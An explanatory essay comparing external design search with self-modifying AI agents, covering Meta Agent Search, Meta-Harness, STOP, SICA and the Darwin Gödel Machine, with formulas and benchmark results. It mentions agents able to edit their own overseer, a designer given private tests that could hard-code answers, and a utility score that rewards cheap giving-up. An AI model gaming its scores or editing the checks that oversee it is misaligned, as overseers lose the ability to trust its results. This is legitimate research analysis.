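# Designing an AI agent from outside versus letting it rewrite its own code

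## What is an agent's scaffold, and who can change it?

An AI agent consists of a language model, which takes in text and produces text, and a scaffold, the code around the model that turns its text into actions such as opening a file or running a program. Engineers usually write the scaffold by hand, but in the past few years researchers have started using software to write it, in one of two ways. A separate program can design the agent from outside, trying many variants and releasing the best one as a finished product. Or the agent can edit its own code, either to produce its successor or in the middle of its work. The choice affects whether improvements build on one another, how to measure an agent that keeps changing, where a person can step in, and how far the agent's behaviour moves from what its makers tested.

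The idea of a program that rewrites itself is much older than language models. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s about machines that would design better machines. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that changes its own code only after proving mathematically that the change will be an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can supply such proofs for a practical AI system. Current designs instead make the change, run the modified program on test tasks, and check its score.

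### One small coding agent

An agent's scaffold is everything except the model: the prompts (written instructions to the model), the tools, the memory, and the control flow that determines what happens next. Many authors call it a harness. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic model as "LLM + Harness", where LLM stands for large language model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the agent at time t as a pair, Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ is the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and Σ is the scaffold. When only the scaffold changes, Σₜ₊₁ differs from Σₜ while θₜ₊₁ = θₜ.

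*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) starts from a coding agent meant to fix reported bugs in open-source software. The agent consists of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and a scaffold of 142 lines of Python in four files. The model keeps nothing between calls, so `context_mgr.py` rebuilds its input at every turn from the instructions and the history so far. The model replies with text that names an action. `control.py` parses the reply, counts the turns and ends the run after twelve. `action_aci.py` carries out the action (run a shell command, view a file, edit a file, or finish), and the output goes into the history for the next turn. `verify.py` is there to check the work before the run ends, but in the starting version it checks nothing.

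The model's only role is to choose the next action based on the text it receives. The scaffold determines what that text contains, which actions are available and when the run ends.

Shah and Kathrotia tested variants of this scaffold on sixty tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring). Twelve tasks were used to find faults and propose changes, and eight more, the validation set, were used to decide which changes to keep. The other forty formed the held-out test, used only for the final measurement. Half of those forty came from Django, a web framework that never appeared during the search. All the other tasks, including those used in the search, came from SymPy, a mathematics library. Every run took place in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps an agent's commands from reaching anything outside it.

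The original agent solved 2 of the 40 held-out tasks. Most runs spent all twelve turns re-reading long files whose full text piled up in the model's input, and the others declared themselves finished without having changed a line. Gemini 4 models then proposed edits to the scaffold, one file at a time, and each edit had to pass an acceptance gate, the test that a change must pass before it stays. Three of the four edits passed:

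- The new `context_mgr.py` shortens any output more than two turns old and adds a line showing how many turns and edits the run has used.
- The new `action_aci.py` shows files in windows and refuses to finish if nothing has changed.
- The new `verify.py` blocks the exit until there is a change, the edited files compile, and a test run after the last edit succeeds.

The gate rejected the fourth edit, which raised the turn limit in `control.py` from 12 to 18. The edit improved the score on the twelve development tasks, but it lowered the score on the validation set and pushed the agent over its cap of 110,000 tokens per task (tokens are the short chunks of text that models read and write).

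| Scaffold around Gemini 3.8 Flash | Held-out tasks solved, of 40 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 114,800 |
| Original, best of three attempts | 2 | 237,600 |
| Original plus a file of written rules | 1 | 60,500 |
| All four files rewritten at once, no gate | 17 | 451,600 |
| One file at a time, with a gate | 16 | 46,700 |

The model was the same in every row. In the row with written rules, the first rule forbade finishing with an empty or untested change, which was the fault that needed fixing. The share of Django runs that stopped without checking their work still rose from 15% to 30%. The model may or may not follow a rule in a prompt, but it can't skip a check in the code. The best-of-three row tests the obvious, easy alternative to redesigning the scaffold, which is to spend more computation on each task. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*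 (2026) argues that any gain from redesign should be compared with the gain from doing this. Here the extra attempts gained nothing, because the input overflowed in the same way each time.

With forty tasks, scores of 16 and 17 are effectively tied, but the gap between 2 and 16 is hard to attribute to luck. The improvement also held with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon, where the original scaffold solved 4 of 40 tasks and the gated one solved 15. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) compares changing the scaffold around the same model to giving a craftsman with the same hands a new workshop.

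The eightfold gain may not carry over to other scaffolds, because the original one was poor. The mini-SWE-agent scaffold is even shorter, at about 100 lines, but it allows 250 steps. In *LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025), it solved 70.6% of the 500 developer-checked tasks in SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 75.4% when the agent could write its own tools as it worked. The two experiments used different tasks and models, so they are not directly comparable. Still, a gain of a few points seems more realistic than an eightfold one when the model is strong and the starting scaffold is adequate.

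### Who writes the change, and when does it take effect?

In the bug-fixing example, a separate program wrote the edits, and each edit took effect only in the next version of the agent. An agent can also write its own edits, and edits can take effect in the current version. Who writes the edits and when they take effect can vary independently.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, put the difference over who writes the change into formulas. Let π be the agent's way of solving tasks, r its score, and I the procedure that uses the score to produce a new version. For an agent that something else improves,

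πₜ₊₁ = I(πₜ, rₜ).

The procedure I carries no time index, so it is the same at the hundredth round as at the first. For an agent that improves itself towards a stated goal g,

πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g).

The procedure that modifies an agent can stay fixed or modify itself. In Meta Agent Search, a method by Shengran Hu and colleagues, a meta-agent (an agent that writes other agents) produces one design after another and receives each design's score, but its own code does not change. In Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent edits its own codebase, and the edited agent can make the next edit.

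Whether an agent modifies itself depends on whether the edits reach the code that produces them, and which model writes the edits is a poor guide to that. Shah and Kathrotia sort systems partly by whether the same model both does the tasks and proposes the edits, which is useful for planning costs but gives odd results here. In *TTHE*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe Test-Time Harness Evolution, in which one frozen model solves the tasks, proposes the edits and judges them. But the edits change only the task-solving scaffold, and the proposers run inside a different one, so they count as a separate improver. The Darwin Gödel Machine used two models on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming tasks in several languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet powered the agent while it rewrote itself, and OpenAI's o3-mini powered it while it took the test. This is still self-modification because the agent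 had a single codebase.

Timing matters because it affects whether a change can be tested before it is used. Editing a copy keeps the old version and leaves room for a test. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each new agent is tested on a benchmark and joins an archive of earlier versions only if it runs and can still edit code. Gödel Agent replaces its own functions in the computer's memory while the program is running, and the new logic applies from the next step. Test-Time Harness Evolution falls between the two. It makes edits between rounds of work on a batch of tasks, and the version that its judge picks supplies the answers for that same batch. The judge isn't told which answers are correct, so the method could run on live work, though Nie and colleagues used benchmarks to stand in for deployment.

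| Example | Who writes the change | When it takes effect | What the changes cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | A separate meta-agent | In the next version | The meta-agent |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent itself | In the next version, a modified copy | The archive and the rule for choosing which agent to modify next |
| Test-Time Harness Evolution | Separate proposers | During deployment, within and between batches of tasks | The procedure that proposes and selects edits |
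| Gödel Agent | The agent itself | In the running process | The goal and the scoring function |

The right-hand column lists parts of the fixed outer loop, meaning whatever an agent cannot edit. Every system in the table has some, even Gödel Agent, whose designers set out to remove every human-made restriction. The Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed loop is fairly large, and Zhang and colleagues leave making it editable to future work.

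### Labels that mislead

Authors rarely separate when a scaffold changes from who changes it when they name their systems. Xia and colleagues call the Darwin Gödel Machine an "offline" self-improving agent. The term fits the timing, since the system edits copies of itself between evaluations and ends with a static agent. But "offline" also suggests that an engineer's optimizer is changing a passive design, whereas this agent does its own editing.

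The Live-SWE-agent paper says that the agent evolves its own scaffold while solving a problem, but also that the mechanism leaves the underlying scaffold unchanged. These statements are consistent only if "scaffold" has a broader meaning in the first. During a task, the agent writes small scripts and uses them as new tools, but the loop that runs it doesn't change. If tools count as part of the scaffold, as they do in Ren and colleagues' definition, then the agent modifies its own scaffold at run time, but only the tools.

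The most consequential case is AIDE², from the company Weco AI. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that "proposes changes to its own code" over an autonomous run of eight days. According to its method section, however, a separate agent made the changes. The agent being improved began as a pared-down research agent running on Gemini 3 Flash. The agent rewriting it ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and Weco's engineers had developed it over two years. It did not change during the run. In the formula for the loop, only the agent being revised has a step number. The agent revising it has none, as with the procedure I in the external case above. By the two questions, AIDE² belongs in the same row as Meta Agent Search.

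Srikanth and colleagues can defend their use of "recursive self-improvement". They define it as a process in which each accepted rewrite becomes the version that the next round edits, and their run fits that definition. The two agents also share most of their architecture, and in a separate experiment the team put one of the improved agents in the rewriting role, with inconclusive results. But the definition is loose. It would also cover Shah and Kathrotia's 142-line Python bug-fixing agent, where each accepted file became part of the version that the optimizer edited next, and few people would call that self-improvement.

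The looser usage is spreading. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that in work on software agents the term now covers loops that improve something external while the model stays frozen, and it correctly describes AIDE² as an outer agent rewriting an inner one. *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a review, uses the label literally and lists the "8-day self-modification loop" among established facts. Anyone who reads only the review would conclude that an agent had spent eight days improving its own ability to improve itself, which is not what happened in that run.

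### Fixed weights

The model's weights stay fixed in all of these systems. Ren and colleagues treat training the model on its own experience as the other main route to self-improvement, which is usually slower, more expensive and harder to reverse. Some projects combine the two. *JIT-Agent* (2026), for instance, trains a model to write a new scaffold for each task. Its gains come partly from training, so they do not belong in a comparison of ways to change code.

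Keeping the weights fixed makes results easier to interpret. If the score rises, the cause must be the scaffold, extra computation or noise, and Srikanth and colleagues ruled out extra computation by fixing the budget per task. Fixed weights also limit what any of these methods can achieve, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge of their own system, and tie each result to the model used. Yin and colleagues ran the main comparison for Gödel Agent on GPT-3.5, and the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote itself with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both far behind the models of late 2026. These results are therefore good evidence of how the methods work, but much weaker evidence of how much a current model would gain.

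## How does an external optimizer design a fixed agent?

An external optimizer writes a candidate agent, runs it on sample tasks, records the score and writes another, until the developers stop the loop and release one of the candidates. Because the whole search happens before anyone uses the agent, this is offline design search.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) breaks every method for automatically designing agents into three parts: a search space, a search algorithm and an evaluation function.

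The search space is the set of agents that the optimizer can write. Promptbreeder, an earlier system, rewrites only an agent's prompts, so it can't change the steps the agent follows. Hu and colleagues made the space as large as they could by having the optimizer write agents in Python. Like most programming languages, Python can express any computation, so in principle the optimizer could write any agent.

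The search algorithm chooses which candidate to try next, dividing a limited number of attempts between refining designs that already score well and trying unfamiliar ones. The evaluation function scores each candidate, usually by the share of sample tasks it solves, but it can include other measures. For example, *MoMHa* (2026) describes a search that scores candidates on accuracy, safety and the number of tokens used.

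Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, write the whole problem as one formula. Let H be the scaffold, M the model, X the range of tasks, τ the record of one run and r the score for that run. The search looks for

H* = arg max_H E[r(τ, x)], with x drawn from X and τ from p_M(H, x).

H* is the scaffold with the highest average score when model M works on tasks from X. The best scaffold may be different for another model or range of tasks. In practice the optimizer can't compute the average over all of X, so it uses a sample, sometimes as small as twenty tasks. A candidate can score highest partly because it suits that sample.

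### Meta Agent Search, step by step

Hu and colleagues built Meta Agent Search to show that the idea works. Their framework, which is under 100 lines, handles routine work such as sending a prompt to a model and reading the reply, so the meta-agent only has to write one Python function, `forward`, which takes a task and returns an answer. A simple `forward` calls the model once, while an elaborate one may call it dozens of times, run the results and compare them.

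1. The archive starts with agents that people designed. One asks the model to reason in writing before it answers, another has the model criticise and revise its own answer, and a third sets up a debate between several copies of the model.
2. The meta-agent receives the framework code, a description of the tasks, the whole archive with its scores, and an instruction to propose "interestingly new agents". It replies with its reasoning, a name and the complete code of a new `forward`.
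3. The meta-agent reviews its design twice. In the first pass it compares the design with the archive, replaces it if it is too similar to an earlier one, and looks for mistakes. In the second it checks the code against a list of common errors that Hu and colleagues wrote.
4. The program runs the new agent on the validation tasks. If the code crashes, the meta-agent gets the error message and tries a repair, up to five times.
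5. The agent goes into the archive with its score, and the next round begins.

The loop adds every new design to the archive, even weak ones, because Hu and colleagues expected ideas from weak designs to be useful later.

"Automated Design of Agentic Systems" used ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, for its main case study. In each ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The study used only puzzles with grids of at most five by five, 20 for validation and 60 for testing. GPT-4 wrote the agents over 25 rounds. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 to save money and tried every puzzle five times.

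The best agent from the search solved 13.7% of the test puzzles, while the five hand-designed agents solved between 4.0% and 8.0%. The best agent got about 41 of 300 attempts right and the best hand-designed one got 24, and the confidence intervals overlap. Hu and colleagues also picked their top agents by test accuracy, so the 60 puzzles were not strictly a held-out test, and the highest of about two dozen noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. I still expect some of the gap to be real, since all three top agents beat every hand-designed agent when GPT-4 ran them. The results on larger test sets are more reliable. On 800 school mathematics problems in several languages, the best agent from the search scored 53.4% and the best hand-designed one scored 39.0%. On graduate-level science questions, the gap was only three points, which is within the margin of error.

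The winning ARC agent has the model write five candidate programs and keeps those that get at least one example right. In separate calls, the model then comments on each program in the style of a human reviewer and as three experts, on efficiency, readability and simplicity. It revises each program up to three times based on the comments, and a last call combines the best three.

To remove repetition, one line in the published code splits all the comments into single words, drops the duplicates and joins the rest in no particular order. The model therefore gets a jumble of words instead of the structured feedback the design calls for. The search kept this agent because it scored well, and the score doesn't measure whether each step makes sense.

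### What changes during the search

Only the archive in the meta-agent's prompt changes from one round to the next. The instructions, the list of common errors, the rules for review and repair, the validation tasks, the weights of both models and the code that assembles the prompt all stay the same. Hu and colleagues mention as future work that the method could also be applied to the meta-agent, since it is an agent too.

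At release, the developers freeze the chosen `forward` function, the prompts inside it, the framework code it depends on and the choice of model. The archive and the meta-agent are no longer needed. The agent can still behave differently from task to task because its code may branch, but the branches are fixed.

So if later designs are better for any reason other than the number of attempts, that reason has to be the archive. Hu and colleagues thought the archive did help. In their ARC run, many later designs built on a pattern from round 3 (write several answers, refine them, combine the best), and the winner's feedback scheme drew on ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12. But this describes one run, and later designs would borrow from earlier ones whether or not the borrowing helped, since the meta-agent has the earlier ones in its prompt.

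### Does the designer learn from its earlier designs?

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) kept the set-up of Meta Agent Search, with GPT-4o designing and GPT-3.5 executing, and varied only which part of the archive the meta-agent received. One version received the whole archive, as in the original. Another received only the seven starting agents, so it produced each new design without seeing its earlier ones. A third received the seven best agents so far. Each version ran three times on four benchmarks, with 30 rounds per run. El and colleagues then tested the agent with the best training score from each run on separate questions.

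| Earlier agents in the designer's prompt | Reading | Mathematics | General knowledge | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search: best starting agent | 64.8 | 38.4 | 62.8 | 30.0 | 49.0 |
| All earlier designs | 71.9 | 41.2 | 66.2 | 29.7 | 52.2 |
| Starting agents only | 72.6 | 51.8 | 67.8 | 31.3 | 55.9 |
| Seven best so far | 73.2 | 53.5 | 65.8 | 28.5 | 55.2 |

Search beat the starting agents on average, but it did worse with the full archive than with no memory. Mathematics accounts for almost three quarters of that difference, and the two versions are within two points of each other on the other three benchmarks. Each version was also run only three times, which is few given how much the scores vary between runs.

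El and colleagues conclude that keeping an archive of only the best seven agents works better than ignoring earlier designs. Their training scores support this slightly (60.3 against 60.0 for the best agent, with a clearer gap further down the ranking), but the version without memory has the higher average test score. The experiment supports the claim that thirty attempts are better than none, but gives little reason to think that the thirtieth attempt benefits from the previous twenty-nine. This fits with an experiment by Hu and colleagues, in which a search that started from an empty archive still beat the hand-designed agents, and did better in mathematics than a search that started with the usual agents.

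El and colleagues also checked whether the agents discarded by the search would be worth keeping, for instance by sending each question to the agent best suited to it. The agents mostly succeeded on the same questions, so keeping several would add little. This strengthens the case for releasing a single agent, although in most of their tests even the best agent did not repay the cost of finding it.

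### Giving the designer the full record

Each entry in the archive of Meta Agent Search consists of the design idea, the code and an overall score. If an agent scores 30%, the meta-agent cannot find out which questions the agent failed or at which step. Hu and colleagues suggested also giving the designer the detailed logs, and Lee and colleagues built a system that does so.

The designer in Meta-Harness is Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each earlier candidate has a folder with its source code, scores and execution traces (the prompts, tool calls and model outputs from each run). A single evaluation can produce up to ten million tokens of this material, far more than fits into a prompt, so the designer searches the folders with command-line tools and opens the files it needs. In one Meta-Harness run, it opened a median of 82 files per round, with about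 as many traces as source files.

In each round, the designer writes a few new scaffolds, a quick check weeds out those that don't run, and a separate program evaluates the rest and saves the results. The designer can build on any earlier candidate. A typical run tries about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds and returns the Pareto frontier, which is every candidate that no other beats on all measures at once, such as accuracy and input length. The designer never gets the results on the final test set.

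Lee and colleagues tested whether the traces matter on a task where a model sorts texts into categories and learns from labelled examples as it goes. They ran the search with different amounts of information and compared the scores on the search tasks:

- With code and scores only, the median candidate scored 34.6% and the best 41.3%.
- With summaries written by a model added, the figures were 34.9% and 38.7%.
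- With the raw traces, they were 50.0% and 56.7%.

A control in the same paper made independent attempts from the starting scaffold, with no history, and had a median of 34.0% and a best of 44.2%. So a designer with code and scores did about as well as one with no history, which El and colleagues had also found with older models. Together, the results suggest that Meta Agent Search was right to keep an archive but put the wrong things in it. This comparison covers only one kind of task and one designer, though, and Lee and colleagues leave other designers to future work.

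The log of a different search, on programming and system administration tasks, shows how traces can help. The starting scaffold, Terminus-KIRA, scored 64.4% in the search. The designer's first two candidates each fixed a different bug, but both scored below 60%. In the third round, the designer noted that both candidates also included a new prompt telling the agent to clean up after itself, and that the agent had been deleting files it still needed. The designer could not have learned about the deleted files from the scores alone. It removed the prompt and kept the fixes, and the score rose to 63.3%. Three more attempts to change how the agent finishes a task or handles its output also lowered the score. In round seven, the designer left those parts unchanged and added about 80 lines that list the installed languages, the files and the available memory before the model's first turn. This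 was the best candidate of the run.

The size of the gains depends on the test. In text classification, the scaffold that Lee and colleagues selected scored 48.6% on held-out tests, against 40.9% for the best hand-designed one. Nearly all of the gain came from predicting criminal charges and diagnoses, and the selected scaffold did slightly worse on chemistry. In olympiad mathematics, Meta-Harness designed a method for looking up similar solved problems. This method raised the average score of five models on 200 new problems by 4.7 points over no lookup, but by only 1.3 points over a standard keyword search. Lee and colleagues describe all five models as held out, although they had used one of them to select the scaffold. That model gained less than the average, so including it probably didn't inflate the result.

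The programming result is the weakest evidence of the three. The new scaffold solved 76.4% of the tasks in TerminalBench-2 with Claude Opus 4.6, while Terminus-KIRA solved 74.7% and the best hand-built agent on the public leaderboard solved 81.8%. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the gain over Terminus-KIRA is less than two tasks, and the search had used the same 89 tasks. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the benchmark is too small to split and that other teams tune on it too. They also searched the new code for text copied from the tasks. Still, the result shows how far one can push a benchmark score and gives little evidence about performance on new tasks.

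Later users of the method have been more careful on this point. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) describes a set-up that selects a scaffold on validation tasks, then compares it with the starting one on a common test set over repeated runs. *HERO* (2026), which reruns Meta-Harness with GPT-5 as the designer, keeps the starting scaffold if no candidate beats it. This is sensible because a search can easily fail to find anything better.

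Meta-Harness is still an external optimizer with a fixed designer. Its history grows, but Claude Code and its instructions don't change during a run. The designer improves only when people switch to a stronger model or rewrite the instructions between runs. Lee and colleagues found that refining the instructions improved the search more than adding rounds or candidates, and they recommend a few short trial runs just to refine them.

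### What a fixed agent can and cannot do

A search like this produces a small amount of code, which in Meta-Harness is a single Python file of 100 to 1,000 lines. The developers can test the file, have someone review and approve it, and install the same version everywhere. If it fails months later, they can rerun that version on the same input. Reading the code is also a way to check the search. Lee and colleagues point out that a scaffold that has memorised its sample tasks will contain hard-coded answers that a reader can find, whereas the same fault in a model's weights is invisible. The reader has to be thorough, or they will miss a line that scrambles the feedback.

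Exact reproduction also requires the same model. If the provider updates the model, the agent changes even though its scaffold is fixed, which is why Hu and colleagues list the dated version of every model they used. Even with the same model, output varies from run to run, so a developer can reproduce a success rate but seldom a particular answer.

A fixed agent can deal with variation that its code anticipates. The scaffold with the environment listing, for example, finds out which tools a machine has before the model starts work. A fixed agent can also do reasonably well on tasks that the search never included. On nine new datasets, Lee and colleagues' text classification scaffold averaged 73.1%, against 70.2% for the best hand-designed alternative.

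A fixed agent can't change its own design when something changes that its code doesn't anticipate, such as a tool's output format, the kind of work users bring or the model itself. The ARC agents show how a change of model can affect performance. The agent that came first with GPT-3.5 scored 38.7% when Hu and colleagues ran it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, slightly below the 39.3% of a simple hand-designed agent that revises its own answers. The agent that had come third with GPT-3.5 scored 48.3%. Hu and colleagues think that GPT-3.5 was poor at judging its own answers and needed the elaborate feedback, while stronger models did better with simpler feedback and more rounds of revision. The problem doesn't affect every design equally, as the mathematics scaffold from Meta-Harness helped all five models. But an agent already in use can't find out whether its own design will work well with a new model.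 The developers have to notice that the scaffold no longer fits, run the search again, and test and approve the new version before anyone can use it.

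## How does an agent write its own next version?

A coding agent could do some of this redesign work itself, because its scaffold is software and it is built to edit software. In version-by-version self-modification, the agent edits a copy of its own code, and if the copy passes a check, it replaces the original or joins an archive. The systems built so far differ mainly in how strict the check is and how much of the system the agent can edit.

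### A check by proof

The most demanding check is the Gödel machine's mathematical proof. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be a poor one, and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms, formal statements that describe the hardware, the rewards, whatever is known about the environment, and the program's own starting code. The axioms include a utility function, usually the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

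u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)].

Here s is the state of the machine, Env the state of its environment, r(t) the reward at step t, and T the last step of the machine's life. The searcher produces pairs, each made up of a candidate rewrite and a proof about it. It runs a rewrite only after proving this statement:

u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the current code and go on searching).

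If the machine keeps its current code, the searcher might still find a better rewrite later, so the right-hand side already includes the value of waiting. A rewrite that satisfies the inequality is therefore worth more than holding out for an alternative, and Schmidhuber calls it globally optimal in this sense. The proof also accounts for the effect on later rewrites, since the new program will make them. The machine only has to prove which utility is larger, without calculating either. For example, if a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher, it may be easy to prove that the time saved over a long life outweighs the moment needed to install it.

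Schmidhuber acknowledges that a Gödel machine must pass up any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Some real benefits may be unprovable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. A machine with limited time and memory must also pass up improvements whose proofs are too long. Also, if its axioms describe the environment wrongly, a valid proof can justify a harmful change.

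For an agent built on a language model, the axioms are the main obstacle. Proving that a new tool will help would require formal statements about how the model reacts to the tool's description and output on every kind of task, and nobody has these. Plausible guesses can't replace them because they may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a tool that runs tests, which ought to help any coding agent but may confuse one if the tool was tuned for a different set-up.

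Current systems instead test the changed program, which gives up most of what the proof provided. A test covers a limited number of tasks, its score is noisy, and it doesn't measure how well the changed program will make the next change. A harmful edit can pass, and the damaged program may then write the next edit.

### An improver that improves itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built one of the simplest working versions of the idea. Its central object is an improver, a short program I that receives a utility function u, a piece of code s that u can score, and a language model L. It returns a new piece of code,

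s′ = I(u, s, L),

which should score higher than s. Zelikman and colleagues wrote the first one, the seed improver, by hand. It prompts the model for several improved versions of s, scores each with u and returns the best.

Since the improver is itself a piece of code, it can take the place of s. For that it needs a score for improvers, which Zelikman and colleagues call the meta-utility. It measures how well an improver improves other programs, averaged over a set D of tasks:

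û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D.

The self-improvement step is then a single line:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

In the first round, the seed improver I₀ receives its own source code as the code to improve. It prompts the model for rewrites, tests each rewrite by using it to improve the task programs, and returns the one whose results score best, which becomes I₁. In the second round, I₁ does the same to itself, using whatever search method the first round wrote into it.

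Most of the experiments used a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A hidden rule labels each string of ten bits by whether certain positions contain an odd or even number of ones, and a few of the labels are wrong. A program has to infer the rule from examples and label new strings. With GPT-4, the improvers' programs became more accurate on new instances over one to three rounds, averaged across five runs. Zelikman and colleagues then took an improver from the fourth round and, without further optimization, gave it five tasks not used in its development. It beat the seed improver on all five, but the gains varied. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on finding values that satisfy a random logical formula, and from 20.6% to 22.1% on assigning facilities to locations.

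GPT-4 used well-known search methods, most commonly beam search, which keeps the best few attempts and extends each of them. An improver from the tenth round of one run kept its top three solutions and adjusted how randomly the model sampled, based on whether more or less random sampling had been working better.

Without a proof, a weaker model's rewrites can make the improver worse. With GPT-3.5, only 3 of 25 runs produced a gain of at least 3%, and average performance fell as the rounds went on. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed methods, such as replacing random strings, that did little damage to a short task program but corrupted the improver's longer code. In other runs, the selected improver returned whatever code it received, so no later round could change anything. STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so it has no earlier version to return to.

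The meta-utility is also an indirect measure. Zelikman and colleagues reason that a program good at improving other code is more likely to be good at improving itself, but they note that this may not hold in a given run. They don't call the system full recursive self-improvement, because the language model stays the same. They also doubt that its scaffolds are better than those experts write by hand.

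### From a short program to a whole codebase

STOP rewrites a program about a page long. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) applies the approach to an agent's entire codebase. Its system, SICA, starts with tools for opening, closing and overwriting files and running shell commands, and with sub-agents that take on parts of a task. It also has an overseer, a separate model call that checks the run every 30 seconds and can send the agent a message or stop it if it gets stuck. The agent can edit all of this code, including the overseer.

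In each round, SICA tests the newest version on a set of benchmarks and saves the results. It then takes the best version so far and has that version study the archive, pick an improvement and write it into its own code. The best version is the one with the highest average utility, where

U = 0.5 · score + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, time/300 s)),

and the system halves U if the agent runs past the limit of 300 seconds. An agent that solves a task for $2 in two minutes gets 0.85, and one that fails at the same cost and speed gets 0.35. But an agent that gives up at once, having spent nothing, gets 0.5, which is about what it would get for solving the task at a cost of $10 in just under five minutes. A formula like this can therefore favour a version that is cheap over one that solves more tasks.

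Robeyns and colleagues ran fifteen rounds for about $7,000, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a random set of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the success rate rose from 17% for the starting agent to 53% for version 14 and 51% for version 15. Across all the benchmarks, the average cost per problem fell from $1.91 to $1.70 and the average time from 130 to 115 seconds. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems, the score rose from 65% to 71%.

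The starting agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it, which is slow and uses many tokens. It soon wrote itself tools that edit a range of lines or apply a list of differences. In version 9 it added a tool that analyses the structure of Python code to find where a function or variable is defined. That version scored 47% on SWE-bench, up from 27% for version 8. Robeyns and colleagues remark that the tool may have taken advantage of nearly all the benchmark code being in Python.

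Progress was uneven. Version 4 solved 38% of the SWE-bench tasks, version 8 solved 27%, version 12 solved 44%, and version 13 solved 27%. The same 50 tasks also helped determine which version would do the editing, so the best score is probably somewhat inflated, but a rise of 36 points is much too large to be due to luck alone.

In a second experiment, the agent improved very little on a mathematics competition (AIME 2024) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). Its reasoning sub-agent ran on o3-mini, which scores 87% and 79% on these tests without any scaffold, while the whole agent averaged 76%. In many runs the main agent just passed the question to the sub-agent. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the reasoning steps added during self-improvement interrupted the model's own reasoning. Better tools help with tasks that involve finding and editing files, but they add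 little when the model can answer a question directly.

### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

SICA always edits its best version, so it never builds on a version that scores badly now but contains a useful idea. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps all its working versions and uses some randomness to choose which one to edit next.

**Choosing a parent.** The program first gives each agent i in the archive a weight based on its benchmark score αᵢ and on nᵢ, the number of its children that can still edit code:

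wᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + nᵢ).

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all agents' weights. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times the 0.047 of a childless agent that solves 20%. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight drops to 0.05 and the two are almost equally likely to be chosen. High scorers therefore tend to be chosen first, but every agent keeps some chance of being chosen.

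Zhang and colleagues also tried SICA's rule of always editing the best agent. That rule's best result on SWE-bench was 39.7%, compared with 50.0% for the weighted choice. Three runs of the full method on Polyglot had a standard deviation of only 2.3 points, so the ten-point gap is less likely to be chance, although runs on SWE-bench may vary more.

In Zhang and colleagues' implementation, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, analyses the parent agent's logs under a fixed prompt, although they describe the parent as analysing its own logs. The prompt contains the agent's code, the log of a task it failed, the bug report, the agent's attempted fix, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. It instructs o1 to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability and to avoid anything that would help with only one repository. Since o1 receives the private tests, it could in principle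 suggest hard-coding the answers. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

From its list of possible improvements, o1 picks one and describes it as a GitHub issue, a format software developers use to request features. The parent receives this text as its next task.

The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, handles the issue like any other programming task, except that it edits a copy of its own repository, and the edited copy is the child. The parent has only the tools it inherited, which for the first agent are a shell and an editor that displays and overwrites whole files.

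This step depends on the assumption, which Zhang and colleagues call key, that a higher score on coding tasks means greater skill at editing oneself. The assumption is reasonable here, because adding a feature to a Python repository is close to what the benchmark measures. But the score is a less direct test of that skill than measuring how good an agent's children are.

The child agent goes through up to three stages of testing. It first attempts 10 tasks, all from Django, to show that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two agents in the archive, it attempts another 140. The stages save money, since running 60 tasks costs about $350 and many children don't need a precise score.

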